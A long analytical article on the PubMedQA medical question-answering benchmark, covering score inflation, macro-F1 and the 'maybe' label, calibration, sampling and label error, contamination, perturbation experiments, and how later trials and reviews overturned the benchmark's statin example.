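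Elshaer and Rashed report 95.0% accuracy on 1,000 items for an ensemble that can only answer "yes" or "no". These cannot be the 1,000 labelled items with their original labels. About 110 of those are labelled "maybe", so the ensemble would score at most 89%, and dropping them would leave only 890 items. The generated subset has no "maybe" items, and always answering "yes" there scores 92.8%. If the 1,000 items came from that subset, 95.0% is only about two points higher than always answering "yes". The ensemble also added at most two points to the main model, which alone is listed at 94.8% in one place and 93.0% in another. Elshaer and Rashed still compare their result with scores from the standard test, including Codex's 78.2%. The journal version, *CURE* (2025), reports the same 95%.

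The second figure, 96.36%, comes from *Large Language Model Synergy for Ensemble Learning in Medical Question Answering*, in which Yang, Li and colleagues tested an ensemble of four models on 11,269 PubMedQA items. Jin and colleagues had set aside 200,000 of the 211,269 items in the generated subset for training, which leaves exactly 11,269. Yang and colleagues do not say that they used these remaining items, but the match is hard to explain otherwise.

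Two of the four models, Llama2-13B and Vicuna-13B, scored 93.1% and 93.2% on these items, almost the same as always answering "yes". On five-option licensing questions, where guessing gets 20%, they scored 24.6% and 24.1%. The ensemble's 96.36% is no higher than the 96.5% BioBERT scored in 2019 on the held-out part of the generated subset.

### Accuracy, macro-F1 and the missing "maybe"

Jin and colleagues named accuracy and macro-F1 as the benchmark's main measures. Most developers report only accuracy, and just three of the leaderboard's 25 entries include macro-F1.

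Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for "yes", "no" and "maybe", so "maybe" counts for a third of it despite being the label of only 11% of the items. Each F1 score combines precision and recall. For "yes", precision is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the items labelled "yes" that the model answers "yes". F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low.

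Suppose a model makes no mistakes on the "yes" and "no" items but answers "yes" to every "maybe". The test set has 276 items labelled "yes", 169 labelled "no" and 55 labelled "maybe", so the results are:

| Label | Items | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 276 | 276 / 331 = 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| No | 169 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Maybe | 55 | No "maybe" answers | 0.00 | 0.00 |

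The model's accuracy is 445/500, or 89%, higher than any score on the leaderboard. Its macro-F1 is (0.91 + 1.00 + 0) / 3, or about 0.64, which is lower than the annotator's 0.72.

Li's model, with 79.6% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.570, appears to be a weaker version of this imaginary one. At that accuracy, a model that never answered "maybe" could have a macro-F1 of at most about 0.565. Li's result is barely above that limit, so the model very probably got only a few of the 55 "maybe" items right. Gemma 4 had slightly lower accuracy but a slightly higher macro-F1 (0.586), which suggests that it got a few more of them right.

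The annotator who worked without the conclusion did much better on this measure, despite answering fewer questions correctly overall. That annotator's accuracy of 78.0% and macro-F1 of 0.72 imply an F1 of roughly 0.5 on "maybe", assuming about equal performance on "yes" and "no". Claims that models have overtaken people on PubMedQA are therefore true only of accuracy, at least for models with a published macro-F1. From BioBERT in 2019 to Li's model in 2026, accuracy rose by 11.5 points, while macro-F1 rose from 0.53 to 0.57.

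If a developer reports only accuracy, it makes sense for the model to avoid "maybe". If a model gives an item a 40% chance of being labelled "yes", 35% "maybe" and 25% "no", its best single answer is "yes". Because "maybe" is rare, it will seldom be the most probable label, even for a model that often detects mixed findings. A developer could lower the threshold for answering "maybe", which would probably raise macro-F1 and reduce accuracy somewhat.

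Models have similar trouble with the rare third answer on at least one other test. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025) reports results for OpenAI's GPT-5 on about 8,500 questions with the answers "yes", "no" and "no evidence". GPT-5 had an F1 of 0.80 on "yes", 0.61 on "no" and 0.33 on "no evidence", which was the correct answer to about an eighth of the questions. "No evidence" means something different from PubMedQA's "maybe", but in both cases the model has to avoid a definite "yes" or "no". Only one question in eight or nine has such an answer, but mistakes on these questions matter in medicine because a confident "yes" where the evidence is mixed or missing can lead to a prescription.

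Published macro-F1 values also need checking. *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models in Healthcare* (2026) reports accuracies of 59% to 79% on PubMedQA with macro-F1 between 0.28 and 0.38, and attributes the low values to the difficulty of reasoning under uncertainty. With the standard mix of labels, a model that gets 79% right has a macro-F1 of at least about 0.54, even if it fails on every "maybe". The paper must have used a different sample or averaging method, so its macro-F1 values cannot be compared with Li's.

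### Calibration

A model that rarely answers "maybe" could still be useful if its stated confidence were reliable. A reviewer could then accept its high-confidence answers and check the rest by hand.

Liévin and colleagues measured Codex's confidence by having it answer each question 100 times. If 70 of the answers were "yes", they took the model's probability for "yes" to be 70%. They found Codex well calibrated on their medical questions, meaning that answers with a probability of about 70% were right about 70% of the time.

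Li used the expected calibration error. To calculate it, a tester groups answers by stated confidence, finds the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Li's model had an error of 0.040, so its confidence was off by about 4 percentage points on average. The error was 0.058 for Gemma 4 and 0.137 for BioGPT-Large, an older biomedical model. The first two results are respectable, but a model can get a low error without reading the questions, since a baseline that gave every item the same three probabilities had an error of only 0.065.

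Li also checked each label separately. The model's probabilities for "no" were somewhat less extreme than the results justified. Li detected no miscalibration for "maybe", but with only 55 items the test could easily have missed it. The calibration slope, which equals 1 when calibration is perfect, had a 95% interval of 0.54 to 1.31. It is therefore unclear whether the model's "maybe" probabilities can be trusted as a sign of mixed findings, which is what a clinician would most want to know.

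The annotators' disagreements can also help identify doubtful items. *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling* (2026) describes an ensemble trained on both annotators' answers instead of only the final label. On the paper's measure of how well uncertainty estimates work, the ensemble did 14% better than standard models. The annotators' actual disagreements worked even better, 43% better than a single model, but they aren't available for a new abstract.

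Even perfect calibration on PubMedQA would mean only that a model's probabilities match how often the annotators chose each label. A 95% probability of "no" is the probability that the annotators wrote "no", which they also did for studies too small to detect a benefit.

### Sampling error

The 500 test items are a sample of the questions that Jin and colleagues could have used, and another 500 would have given a somewhat different score. For a model with 80% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 3.5 points, either way, from 76.5% to 83.5%. Li drew repeated samples from the 500 items and got an interval of nearly the same width, 76.0% to 83.4%, for the model that scored 79.6%.

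Accuracy on "maybe" is far less certain. If a model answers half of the 55 "maybe" questions correctly, the interval is about 13 points either way. Some of this uncertainty carries over to macro-F1. For a model that gets almost no "maybe" questions right, one more correct "maybe" adds 0.2 points to accuracy and about 1 point to macro-F1.

If only the total scores are known, two models scoring near 80% must differ by about 5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A smaller difference can be enough when both models' answers to each question are available, because only the questions that exactly one model got right affect the gap. With 60 such questions, a difference of about 3 points is enough. Li made this paired comparison for the first two rows below, and the other rows use the published totals.

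| Comparison | Gap | Questions | Beyond sampling error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li's model and BioGPT-Large | 4.4 points | 22 | Yes |
| Gemma 4 and BioGPT-Large | 3.2 points | 16 | No |
| GPT-4 with Medprompt and Med-PaLM 2 | 0.2 points | 1 | No |
| Codex and the annotator | 0.2 points | 1 | No |
| Flan-PaLM and the annotator | 1.0 point | 5 | No |
| GPT-4 with Medprompt and GPT-4 in March 2023 | 6.8 points | 34 | Yes |
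| Codex and BioBERT | 10.1 points | about 50 | Yes |

The progress from 2019 to 2022 is real, but the order of the top ten entries on the leaderboard means very little because they all score between 78.4% and 82.0%, a range of 18 questions.

A gap too large for sampling error to explain may still come from how the testers ran the models. Medprompt is a prompting method, and the two GPT-4 results differ by 6.8 points, nearly twice the spread of the top ten. Liévin and colleagues got 73.2% from InstructGPT, another OpenAI model, when it answered directly, and an average of 59.9% when they asked it to reason step by step first. Li could not obtain the developers' settings for BioGPT-Large and used substitutes chosen in advance. The model scored 75.2%, while its developers had reported 81.0%. At 81.0%, BioGPT-Large would be ahead of Li's model, and the one significant gap in Li's comparison would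 disappear. Li treats the BioGPT-Large result as a reference only.

Developers also reuse the test set. Li does not count the results as confirmation because every version of the model had been evaluated on these 500 questions. Anyone who reports the best of several prompts or versions will tend to pick one whose score is partly due to luck on these particular questions.

### How high could a perfect reader score?

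If some labels are wrong, a model that reads every abstract correctly will score below 100%. Jin and colleagues estimate that as few as 1% of the labels could be wrong.

They reason that a label the annotators agreed on from the start is wrong only if both made the same mistake. Measured against the final labels, the annotator who saw the conclusion was wrong on 9.6% of the test items, and the one who didn't was wrong on 22.0%. If they erred independently, both would be wrong on 2.1% of the items (9.6% × 22.0%). Each item has two possible wrong answers, so they would choose the same one about half the time, or on roughly 1% of the items.

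It is doubtful that the two annotators' errors were independent, because both read the same abstracts and had similar training. A study that confused one would probably confuse the other. If the second annotator erred on half the items the first got wrong, the estimate would rise from 1% to 2.4%.

A more basic problem is that Jin and colleagues calculated the error rates from labels the same two annotators had settled. When both annotators made the same mistake, it became the label, and both were scored as correct. The 9.6% and 22.0% therefore exclude all shared mistakes and can't be used to estimate how common they are.

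The estimate also leaves out the items that the annotators discussed. According to *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling*, their initial answers matched on 69% of the test data, which leaves about 155 of the 500 items for discussion. On 16% of the test data, or about 80 items, one annotator had answered "yes" and the other "no". Combined with the two error rates, these figures imply that on about 21% of the 500 items the final label followed the annotator who had read the conclusion, and on about 9% it followed the other annotator. If one in ten discussions ended in the wrong answer, they would add about 3 percentage points of label error.

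A proper audit would need new readers who had not seen the labels and who worked from the full papers where the abstract was unclear. It would also give a fairer human score. The 78.0% comes from one person, who then helped decide the labels used to score their answers, so an outsider might well score lower. Jin and colleagues call it a lower bound on human performance because several annotators together usually do better than one. Both points are sound, so the 78.0% could overstate or understate human performance.

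Label error may be one reason scores have stayed near 80%, but the "maybe" items account for more of the shortfall. Li's model made 102 mistakes, probably about half of them on the 55 items labelled "maybe". It was right nearly 90% of the time on "yes" and "no" items. Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable for a reader who can't see the papers' conclusions, because the labels lean towards them.

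Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) write in *Medmarks*, a suite of 30 medical benchmarks, that MultiMedQA, which includes PubMedQA, "has mostly saturated" because it consists mainly of questions about medical knowledge that leading models have largely mastered. This explanation fits the collection's exam questions better than PubMedQA, where models still get about a fifth of the answers wrong in published results. PubMedQA is saturated only in the sense that its scores no longer separate good models from slightly better ones. Warner and colleagues also observed, in other datasets, that some new models knew enough to correct poor reference answers. A model that corrected a reference answer on PubMedQA would lose a mark.

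### Reading a high score, a low score and a small gain

A score of about 80% on the standard test is good evidence that a model can tell whether an abstract reports a positive or a negative result, if it did not see the items in training. Without macro-F1, the score is weak evidence that the model notices mixed findings. A score above 90% is a reason to question the test itself. The annotator who had read the authors' conclusions matched only 90.4% of the labels, so a model without the conclusions should not do much better unless it has seen the answers before or the tester used different items. The 95.0% and 96.36% results came from tests that used different items.

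A model can score low for reasons unrelated to how well it reads. In a preliminary test by Yang and colleagues on 200 PubMedQA items, GPT-4 scored 59% and Vicuna-13B scored 89.5%. GPT-4 was probably not the worse reader, since it did far better than Vicuna on both sets of exam questions. In early runs, Warner and colleagues found that their grading program marked some correct answers wrong because the model had ignored the formatting instructions. Small models did this more often, but even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when asked for a short answer.

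Once a tester has ruled out such faults, a low score is stronger evidence about fitness for clinical use than a high one. A model that gets 60% on the standard test does barely better than one that always answers "yes", and a hospital would have good reason not to let it summarise treatment studies. A high score would still leave most of the hospital's questions unanswered, including those about dose and drug interactions.

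A gain of one or two points is not evidence of better reading. Even the 5.2-point drop between Google's two MedGemma models, from 73.4% to 68.2% (26 questions), is within the margin of error of about 5.6 points that applies when only the totals are available. Comparing the two models' answers question by question might show that the drop was real. The individual answers would also show how often each model answered "maybe", and a developer who has run the test already has them.

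## Experiments that change the question, the abstract or the answer options

A model could score 80% on PubMedQA by reading the abstracts, by recalling the papers from its training data or by guessing what a paper with that title probably found. Researchers can tell these apart by altering the items. A model that relies on the abstracts should do much worse without them, change its answer when the reported results change, and keep its answer when only irrelevant details change.

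In the statin item, for example, a tester could swap the two rates, so that 33% of the statin group and 16% of the other patients developed atrial fibrillation. The right answer would then be "no". If the tester changed only the years of the operations, the answer should stay "yes". From the title alone, a model that didn't know the study could only make an informed guess.

Much of this research uses other medical tests, so its relevance to PubMedQA depends on how similar the tasks are.

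### Removing the abstract

One of the closest matches is *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, in which Windisch, Koechli and colleagues (2026) asked three models whether each of 250 randomised cancer trials from seven major journals had met its primary endpoint, the main outcome it was designed to test. The models could answer only "positive" or "negative", and 58.4% of the trials were positive.

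In one condition, the team gave the models only the article's DOI, a string that identifies it. In two others, the team gave them an abstract rewritten to reverse the trial's result and counted an answer as correct if it matched the reversed result.

| What the model received | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 96% | 96% | 97% |
| Title only | 82% | 88% | 79% |
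| DOI only | 67% | 63% | 63% |
| Title and reversed abstract | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| Title, reversed abstract and original DOI | 99% | 97% | 95% |

Always answering "positive" would score 58.4%. With the title alone, the models beat that baseline by between half and four-fifths as much as they did with the title and abstract.

Few of the titles reveal the result. Windisch and colleagues had to edit only 13 of the 250 titles to reverse the trials' results. A model that read the result from those 13 and answered "positive" for the rest would score at most 63.6%. Most of the title-only accuracy must therefore come from recall of the trials or from clues such as the type of drug and cancer. The DOI results are weaker evidence of recall because only GPT-5.2 was clearly above the baseline and a DOI can reveal the journal and year.

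PubMedQA's articles are a random selection and mostly much less famous than trials in *The Lancet*, so recall would probably help less.

Li also removed the article text from another test, Evidence Inference 2.0, which uses full reports of randomised trials. Each question names a treatment, a comparator (what the trial compared it with) and an outcome. The possible answers are that the outcome significantly increased, significantly decreased or did not differ. Li trained a 4-billion-parameter model for this task, starting from the PubMedQA model described earlier. The resulting model answered 92.7% of the questions correctly with the article text, 57.2% with only the title and 51.6% with only the question. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 42.1%.

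This model clearly depends on the article. Titles helped it less than they helped the models in the cancer study, perhaps because a small model stores less about individual trials, or because a title contains little about a trial's secondary outcomes. Li points out that the result doesn't show that the test items were absent from the model's training data. A model that was always given an article during training may fail without one, whether or not it was trained on the test items.

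### Reversing the question

Li also kept the article unchanged and swapped the treatment and the comparator in the question. If a trial found less pain with drug A than with drug B, the answer is "decreased" for A compared with B and "increased" for B compared with A. A model that follows the question should therefore reverse every "increased" or "decreased" answer after the swap.

Li's model reversed only 66.5% of them. This is likely because the first treatment named in the training questions is usually the one the researchers set out to test, so a model can learn to report how that treatment did without checking the order of the treatments. Li added swapped copies of the training questions, but they did not improve validation results enough to keep them. A larger model might do better, but Li did not test one on the swapped questions.

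PubMedQA has no reversed pairs of questions, so this weakness could go unnoticed there. Many of its questions are about whether the treatment under study helps, and a model can often get the label right by checking whether the abstract sounds favourable. That check isn't enough to tell a doctor choosing between two drugs which one did better.

### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test items, or the papers behind them, in a model's training data. PubMedQA's labels have been public since 2019, so a model may have been trained on them. The abstracts are also public on PubMed, where they include the conclusions that the standard test withholds. A developer could therefore remove every copy of the benchmark from the training data and still leave in the conclusions that answer the questions.

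One way to look for contamination is to show a model the first half of a question and see how closely it reproduces the second half. *MedicalAgentsBench for complex medical reasoning* reports such a test on several medical question sets. The median similarity to the original text was only 20% to 25% for OpenAI's models, lower than for several open models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B. Although a close match is strong evidence that a model has memorised a question, the lack of one doesn't rule out contamination.

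*MetaHarmonizer* (2026) shows that a model can learn a source's content without being able to reproduce its exact text, so a poor match to the original text proves little. Five models from Anthropic and Google had to match the column names in biomedical datasets to a public standard. They got 83.0% to 89.7% right, well ahead of a purpose-built program. Three of them could list at least 80% of the standard's identifiers without being shown any, but almost none could continue the official list from a given point. When the researchers rewrote the standard's vocabulary, the models lost their advantage over the program.

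A better check is to compare a model's scores on items published before and after its training. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Clinical Audiology (AUDIOLOGYBENCH)* explains that this was impossible for its 67 case studies because all came from books older than the models. PubMedQA has the same problem, since all its articles date from 2019 or earlier. But researchers still publish papers with questions as titles, so two medically trained annotators could label a few hundred recent ones by the original rules. Li similarly suggests testing models for Evidence Inference on trials that appeared after the model's release.

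Published scores have stayed near 80%, which makes wholesale memorisation unlikely. A model that had memorised the answer key would score close to 100%, and one that recalled every abstract's conclusion should score about 90%. Recall from contaminated training data could still add a few points, and most of the leading models are only a few points apart.

### Changing the evidence

The reversed abstracts in the cancer study are good evidence that the three models based their answers on the text when they had it. All three gave the reversed answer at least 96% of the time, although they could often guess the original result from the title. Adding the original DOI, which might have prompted them to recall the real trial, lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. These models are much newer than most of those with published PubMedQA scores.

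The task was easier than PubMedQA's standard test in one respect, because the abstracts kept their conclusions. Windisch and colleagues edited every conclusion to fit the reversed result, so a model could answer from it without interpreting any figures. A fair equivalent for PubMedQA would leave out the conclusion and reverse the figures in the items that give only numbers.

In clinical decision support, the text a model is given may also be wrong. Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2026) tested how models handle this in *HealthContradict*, using 81 health questions such as "Can coffee help you lose weight?" For each question they collected pairs of web pages, 920 pairs in total, with one page agreeing with the scientific evidence and the other contradicting it. The models answered yes or no with no document, with either page alone, or with both pages in either order.

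The team also ran the smaller models on PubMedQA's 500 test items. The two Meditron models are versions of the general models listed above them, with further training on medical text. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | PubMedQA | No document | Correct page | Incorrect page | Both, correct first | Both, correct last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.2 | 83.3 | 76.7 | 54.7 | 66.0 | 68.5 |
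| Meditron3-Qwen2.5-7B | 74.4 | 83.8 | 87.6 | 41.5 | 70.2 | 63.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2 | 77.9 | 70.0 | 37.8 | 59.6 | 54.4 |
| Meditron3-8B | 76.8 | 82.4 | 91.1 | 60.8 | 79.6 | 79.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | not given | 80.2 | 95.5 | 42.3 | 83.3 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4o | not given | 77.5 | 97.5 | 64.5 | 94.5 | 81.1 |

On PubMedQA, the four smaller models score within 2.6 points of each other, or 13 questions, well within sampling error. On HealthContradict, they differ by up to 21 points when given a correct page and up to 23 when given an incorrect one. A hospital choosing between Llama-3.1-8B and Meditron3-8B would see almost no difference in their PubMedQA scores. But on questions Llama answered correctly without a document, an incorrect page changed its answer 58.7% of the time, compared with 31.9% for Meditron.

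Zhang and colleagues attribute the narrow range on existing benchmarks to their focus on what a model already knows. This makes sense for the exam questions they also used, but PubMedQA supplies the evidence, so a more likely explanation there is that all four models can pick out the main finding of a short, relevant abstract. HealthContradict's pages average 2,347 words and were written to inform or persuade the public, so the answer is harder to find and to judge.

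One of the questions is whether mobile phones cause cancer. The evidence indicates that they don't, and both Llama and Meditron answered "no" without a document, with probabilities of 0.72 and 0.74. When given an incorrect page, Llama switched to "yes" with a probability of 0.87. Meditron still answered "no", but its probability fell to 0.59. Llama was therefore more confident in its wrong answer than in its right one, which would be dangerous if a doctor used that confidence to decide which answers to check.

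Models scored low with an incorrect page partly because they were instructed to answer "based on the given contextual knowledge", so a model that repeated a false claim was following the prompt. HealthContradict counts this as an error, while the cancer study counts it as a success. PubMedQA also counts it as a success, because its labels reward agreement with the abstract whether or not the finding is true. Clinicians need software that reports what a document claims and warns them when the claim conflicts with better evidence.

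The test also has only 81 questions, and always answering "no" would be correct for 73.5% of the pairs. Newer models would probably do better when they have both pages. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 94.5% when the correct page came first and 81.1% when it came last. It is less clear that newer models would resist an incorrect page on its own. In the cancer study, GPT-5.2 accepted 99% of the false abstracts, though nobody had asked it to check them.

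### Knowing a rule and applying it

A model may also have the right medical knowledge and fail to use it. In *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025) gave six models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, short clinical descriptions, each followed by a statement, and asked whether the description supported the statement, contradicted it or left it open. The models averaged 25% on this task but 92% on separate true-or-false questions about the facts involved.

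One case is a 68-year-old woman with diabetes and severe kidney disease who takes 1,000 mg of metformin twice a day. When asked directly, the models almost always recognised that this dose is dangerous for her. In the main task, they had to judge the statement that the treatment should improve her blood sugar, lower her cardiovascular risk and protect her kidneys. The correct answer was "contradiction", but the models averaged 4% on questions of this type.

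That figure probably exaggerates the failure. Random guessing among three answers would score about 33%, so a score near zero suggests that the models applied the answer labels differently from the researchers. Under the paper's definition, a description and a statement contradict each other only if they can't both be true. Metformin could lower this woman's blood sugar and still harm her, so "neutral" was a reasonable answer. The paper is also inconsistent about questions on cause and effect. Its template gives "contradiction" as the right answer, but its discussion praises a model for answering "neutral". Each of the four question types has only ten items, so a few disputed answers can change a score substantially.

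In another example, which is harder to explain away, twenty wounds received silver sulfadiazine cream and eight had healed by day 14. There was no comparison group, so the result can't show whether the cream helped. The models nearly always accepted this when asked directly, but in the main task some answers still concluded that the cream speeds healing because 40% of the wounds had healed.

The evidence is too limited to support Jullien and colleagues' conclusion that these results show a fundamental limit of current models, and newer models may well apply such rules more reliably. The distinction is still useful for interpreting PubMedQA, which tests neither part of it. As the statin item showed, a model gets the same mark whether or not it accounts for a weak study design.

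### Changing the answer options

In ordinary multiple-choice tests, a model can sometimes find the answer by recognising a familiar option. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, the licensing exam set, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". They kept the 68 questions where a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice.

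All six models did worse. The two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, lost the least. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8% and o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%. The other four lost between 26 and 38 points, with Llama-3.3-70B falling the most, from 80.9% to 42.6%.

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons should score the same on both versions because the medicine hasn't changed. But the new version is harder, because a model has to be sure that every remaining option is wrong, while in the original it only has to decide which option is best. Doctors might lose points too, but the study did not test any. It does show that a high MedQA score can depend heavily on having the right answer among the options. The two reasoning models lost less, which suggests that the gap has narrowed as such models have become standard.

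PubMedQA is less open to this shortcut because its three options are the same for every item, so their wording contains no clue to the answer. A more useful change would be to add a fourth option, such as "the study is too small to tell", and see whether models choose it for the inconclusive studies that the annotators labelled "no". Abstention rates vary widely in *Knowing When to Abstain*, which suggests that the results would depend on the set-up.

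Gu (2025) combines several of these changes in a broader set of stress tests that covers medical images as well as text. A version of this preprint appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026 as *Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications*. The researchers removed or swapped images, shuffled the answer options, replaced the wrong options and added "Unknown" as a choice. Leading models could often guess correctly without the key input, and slight changes to a prompt could alter their answers. The models also wrote convincing explanations with faulty reasoning.

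Newer models have scored higher, but higher scores on the original questions are weak evidence of better reasoning, because a model could already do well on some of them without the image it was supposed to interpret. A developer who wants to show that the problem is solved also needs to report scores on the altered questions.

Altered questions can also be unrealistic. Some remove the right answer from the list of options, for example, but real patients don't come with such a list. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a 2026 review, warns that robustness tests can diverge from clinical reality, partly because their data often don't resemble routine records. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* describes an audit that addresses this problem by testing 16 models on both altered MedQA questions and open-ended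 health conversations, to find out whether weaknesses in the first also appear in the second.

A tester could ask models for a short written answer to each PubMedQA question as well as a label, then check whether the written answers include the study's weaknesses when the label is correct.

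## Comparison with later trials, systematic reviews and guidelines

PubMedQA's labels record what individual papers reported, all from 2019 or earlier. A doctor choosing a treatment needs to know what the evidence as a whole indicates now. The benchmark's own example shows how much the two can differ.

### The statin question since 2011

When Sakamoto and colleagues published their study, starting a statin to prevent atrial fibrillation looked like sound practice. *Prevention of Atrial Fibrillation After Cardiac Surgery* reports that in ARMYDA-3, the first randomised trial on the question, atrial fibrillation developed in 35% of 101 patients on atorvastatin and 57% of 99 on a placebo. *Management Strategies in Cardiac Surgery for Postoperative Atrial Fibrillation* cites a pooled analysis of 11 studies with 984 patients, in which statins lowered the rate by 17 percentage points, the same difference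 as in the PubMedQA item. Another review, *Management of postoperative atrial fibrillation*, concluded that preventive treatment with statins "seems to be appropriate". According to the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), European and US guidelines recommended statins around the time of heart surgery based on small trials with limitations.

The STICS trial (Statin Therapy in Cardiac Surgery) then tested the idea on 1,922 patients, almost ten times as many as ARMYDA-3. Half took 20 mg of rosuvastatin a day and half a placebo, for up to eight days before surgery and five days after, while researchers monitored their heart rhythm continuously. NIHR gives the rates of atrial fibrillation as 21.1% with rosuvastatin and 20.5% with the placebo. Acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, affected 24.7% of the rosuvastatin group and 19.3% of the placebo group,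 or about one extra case for every 19 patients treated. The results appeared in 2016, three years before PubMedQA.

STICS differed somewhat from the 2011 study. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Statin Therapy in Cardiac Surgery*, 87% of the patients in STICS had a bypass operation and 10% had only a valve replaced, whereas Sakamoto and colleagues excluded valve surgery. This difference probably matters little, because rosuvastatin did not help any subgroup the researchers tested. The choice of drug could matter more, since the 2011 abstract doesn't name the statins the patients took.

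The length of treatment may also differ. Sakamoto and colleagues compared people who were already taking statins with people who were not. STICS tested a short course, and a third of its patients had been on statins but stopped before enrolling. The trial doesn't rule out a benefit from years of treatment, but that isn't an option for patients who are about to have surgery.

Two later analyses pooled the randomised trials and reached different answers. Li, Shi and colleagues combined 18 trials with 3,995 patients in *Perioperative statin administration with decreased risk of postoperative atrial fibrillation* (2017). Atrial fibrillation was 31% less common with statins (risk ratio 0.69), but they found this benefit only in bypass patients. The Cochrane systematic review *Preoperative statin therapy for adults undergoing cardiac surgery* (2024) excluded trials without a registered protocol,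 a public plan that makes it harder for researchers to change their outcomes after seeing the data. The remaining eight trials included more patients (5,592) and gave a risk ratio of 0.87 (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 1.05).

The Cochrane result is more credible because of the stricter entry rule, but it doesn't prove that statins have no effect. The reviewers rated this evidence as low-certainty and concluded that statins "may" make little or no difference to atrial fibrillation. They were even less certain about kidney failure, with a risk ratio of 1.04 and an interval from 0.80 to 1.34. The kidney injuries in STICS therefore justify caution but don't establish that statins harm the kidneys.

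Studies without randomisation can give either answer from the same patients, depending on the analysis. *Relationship between preoperative statins use and atrial fibrillation (AF) after cardiac surgery* describes 7,276 patients, about half of them on statins. When the researchers adjusted for other risk factors with a regression model, statins made no detectable difference. But statins appeared to help when the researchers matched 1,528 patients on statins with 1,528 others who had been about equally likely to receive them.

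Here is how PubMedQA's rules would probably label each of these results, along with the earlier study that found less atrial fibrillation only at higher doses of simvastatin:

| Evidence | Patients | Atrial fibrillation with statins, compared with none | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study of simvastatin dose | 1,936 | 31% against 29% | No, or maybe because of the dose finding |
| Sakamoto and colleagues | 203 | 16% against 33% | Yes |
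| Study of 7,276 patients, regression | 7,276 | Odds ratio 0.98 (0.86 to 1.11) | No |
| Same study, matched patients | 3,056 | 20.4% against 24.9% | Yes |
| STICS | 1,922 | 21.1% against 20.5% | No |
| Li and colleagues | 3,995 | Risk ratio 0.69 (0.56 to 0.86) | Yes |
| Cochrane review | 5,592 | Risk ratio 0.87 (0.72 to 1.05) | No |

A model could get all seven right without being able to determine whether statins work. That requires giving some of these results more weight than others, and PubMedQA never presents two papers together.

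Current guidance has moved away from statins for preventing atrial fibrillation after heart surgery. *The Society of Thoracic Surgeons 2026 Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Chatterjee, Grant and colleagues, 2026) makes 15 recommendations on the condition. Cardiovascular Business lists all of them in *How to prevent the most common complication after heart surgery*, and none mentions statins. The guideline advises against botulinum toxin injections and high-dose antioxidant vitamins, but not against statins.

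A model that answers "yes" to the statin item is correct on the benchmark. But the same answer is poor advice if it is used as a reason to start a statin a week before bypass surgery, because the drug probably does little or nothing for heart rhythm and may harm the kidneys. Many of these patients should take a statin anyway because they have narrowed coronary arteries, and NIHR notes that statins have proven long-term benefits in limiting further damage and preventing deaths from heart disease. The item does not mention this reason for prescribing one.

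### How often trials overturn accepted practice

A medical reversal occurs when a randomised trial shows that an established practice is no better than what came before it or than doing less. In *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) searched for reversals in 3,017 trials from *JAMA*, *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, most of them published between 2003 and 2017. They found 396 reversals (13% of the trials), a third of which involved a medication.

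The denominator of the 13% figure includes 1,373 trials of new practices, which could not count as reversals. Among the other 1,644 trials, which tested established practices, the share is 24%. A similar search of cancer journals, *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, found 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices, or 13%.

The reversal on off-pump bypass surgery resembles the statin case. In this operation, the surgeon works on a beating heart instead of stopping it and using a heart-lung machine. Observational studies in the 1990s linked this method to better early outcomes, and surgeons took it up again. In a later trial of 2,203 patients, those who had off-pump surgery were 28% more likely to die within five years. A 1990s abstract on the early outcomes could have received the label "yes".

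These rates probably overstate how much of medicine is wrong, because researchers tend to test the practices they doubt and leading journals tend to publish surprising results. Herrera-Perez and colleagues also count some inconclusive trials as reversals. In one such trial, women who had yearly mammograms from about the age of 40 were 17% less likely to die of breast cancer, but the confidence interval ran from 34% less likely to 4% more likely. That result doesn't settle whether screening works at that age, and a "no" in PubMedQA often leaves its question open too. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals, about 13% of the trials of established practices.

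These percentages don't apply directly to PubMedQA, because many of its items aren't about an established treatment and many come from studies weaker than a randomised trial, whose results are probably less likely to last. Nobody seems to have checked the labels systematically against later evidence. A useful first check would cover only the treatment questions, roughly a quarter of the items, and compare each label with the newest systematic review on the subject.

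### Spin in the abstract

A label can also be a poor guide to the paper it came from if the abstract contains spin, which is reporting that makes a study's results look more favourable than the data warrant. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2010 study by Boutron and colleagues that found spin in about 60% of the abstracts of trials whose main result was not statistically significant.

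PubMedQA withholds the conclusion from the model, which removes one common place for spin. But the first annotator read the conclusion, and an author can also spin the results section by emphasizing whichever outcome went well.

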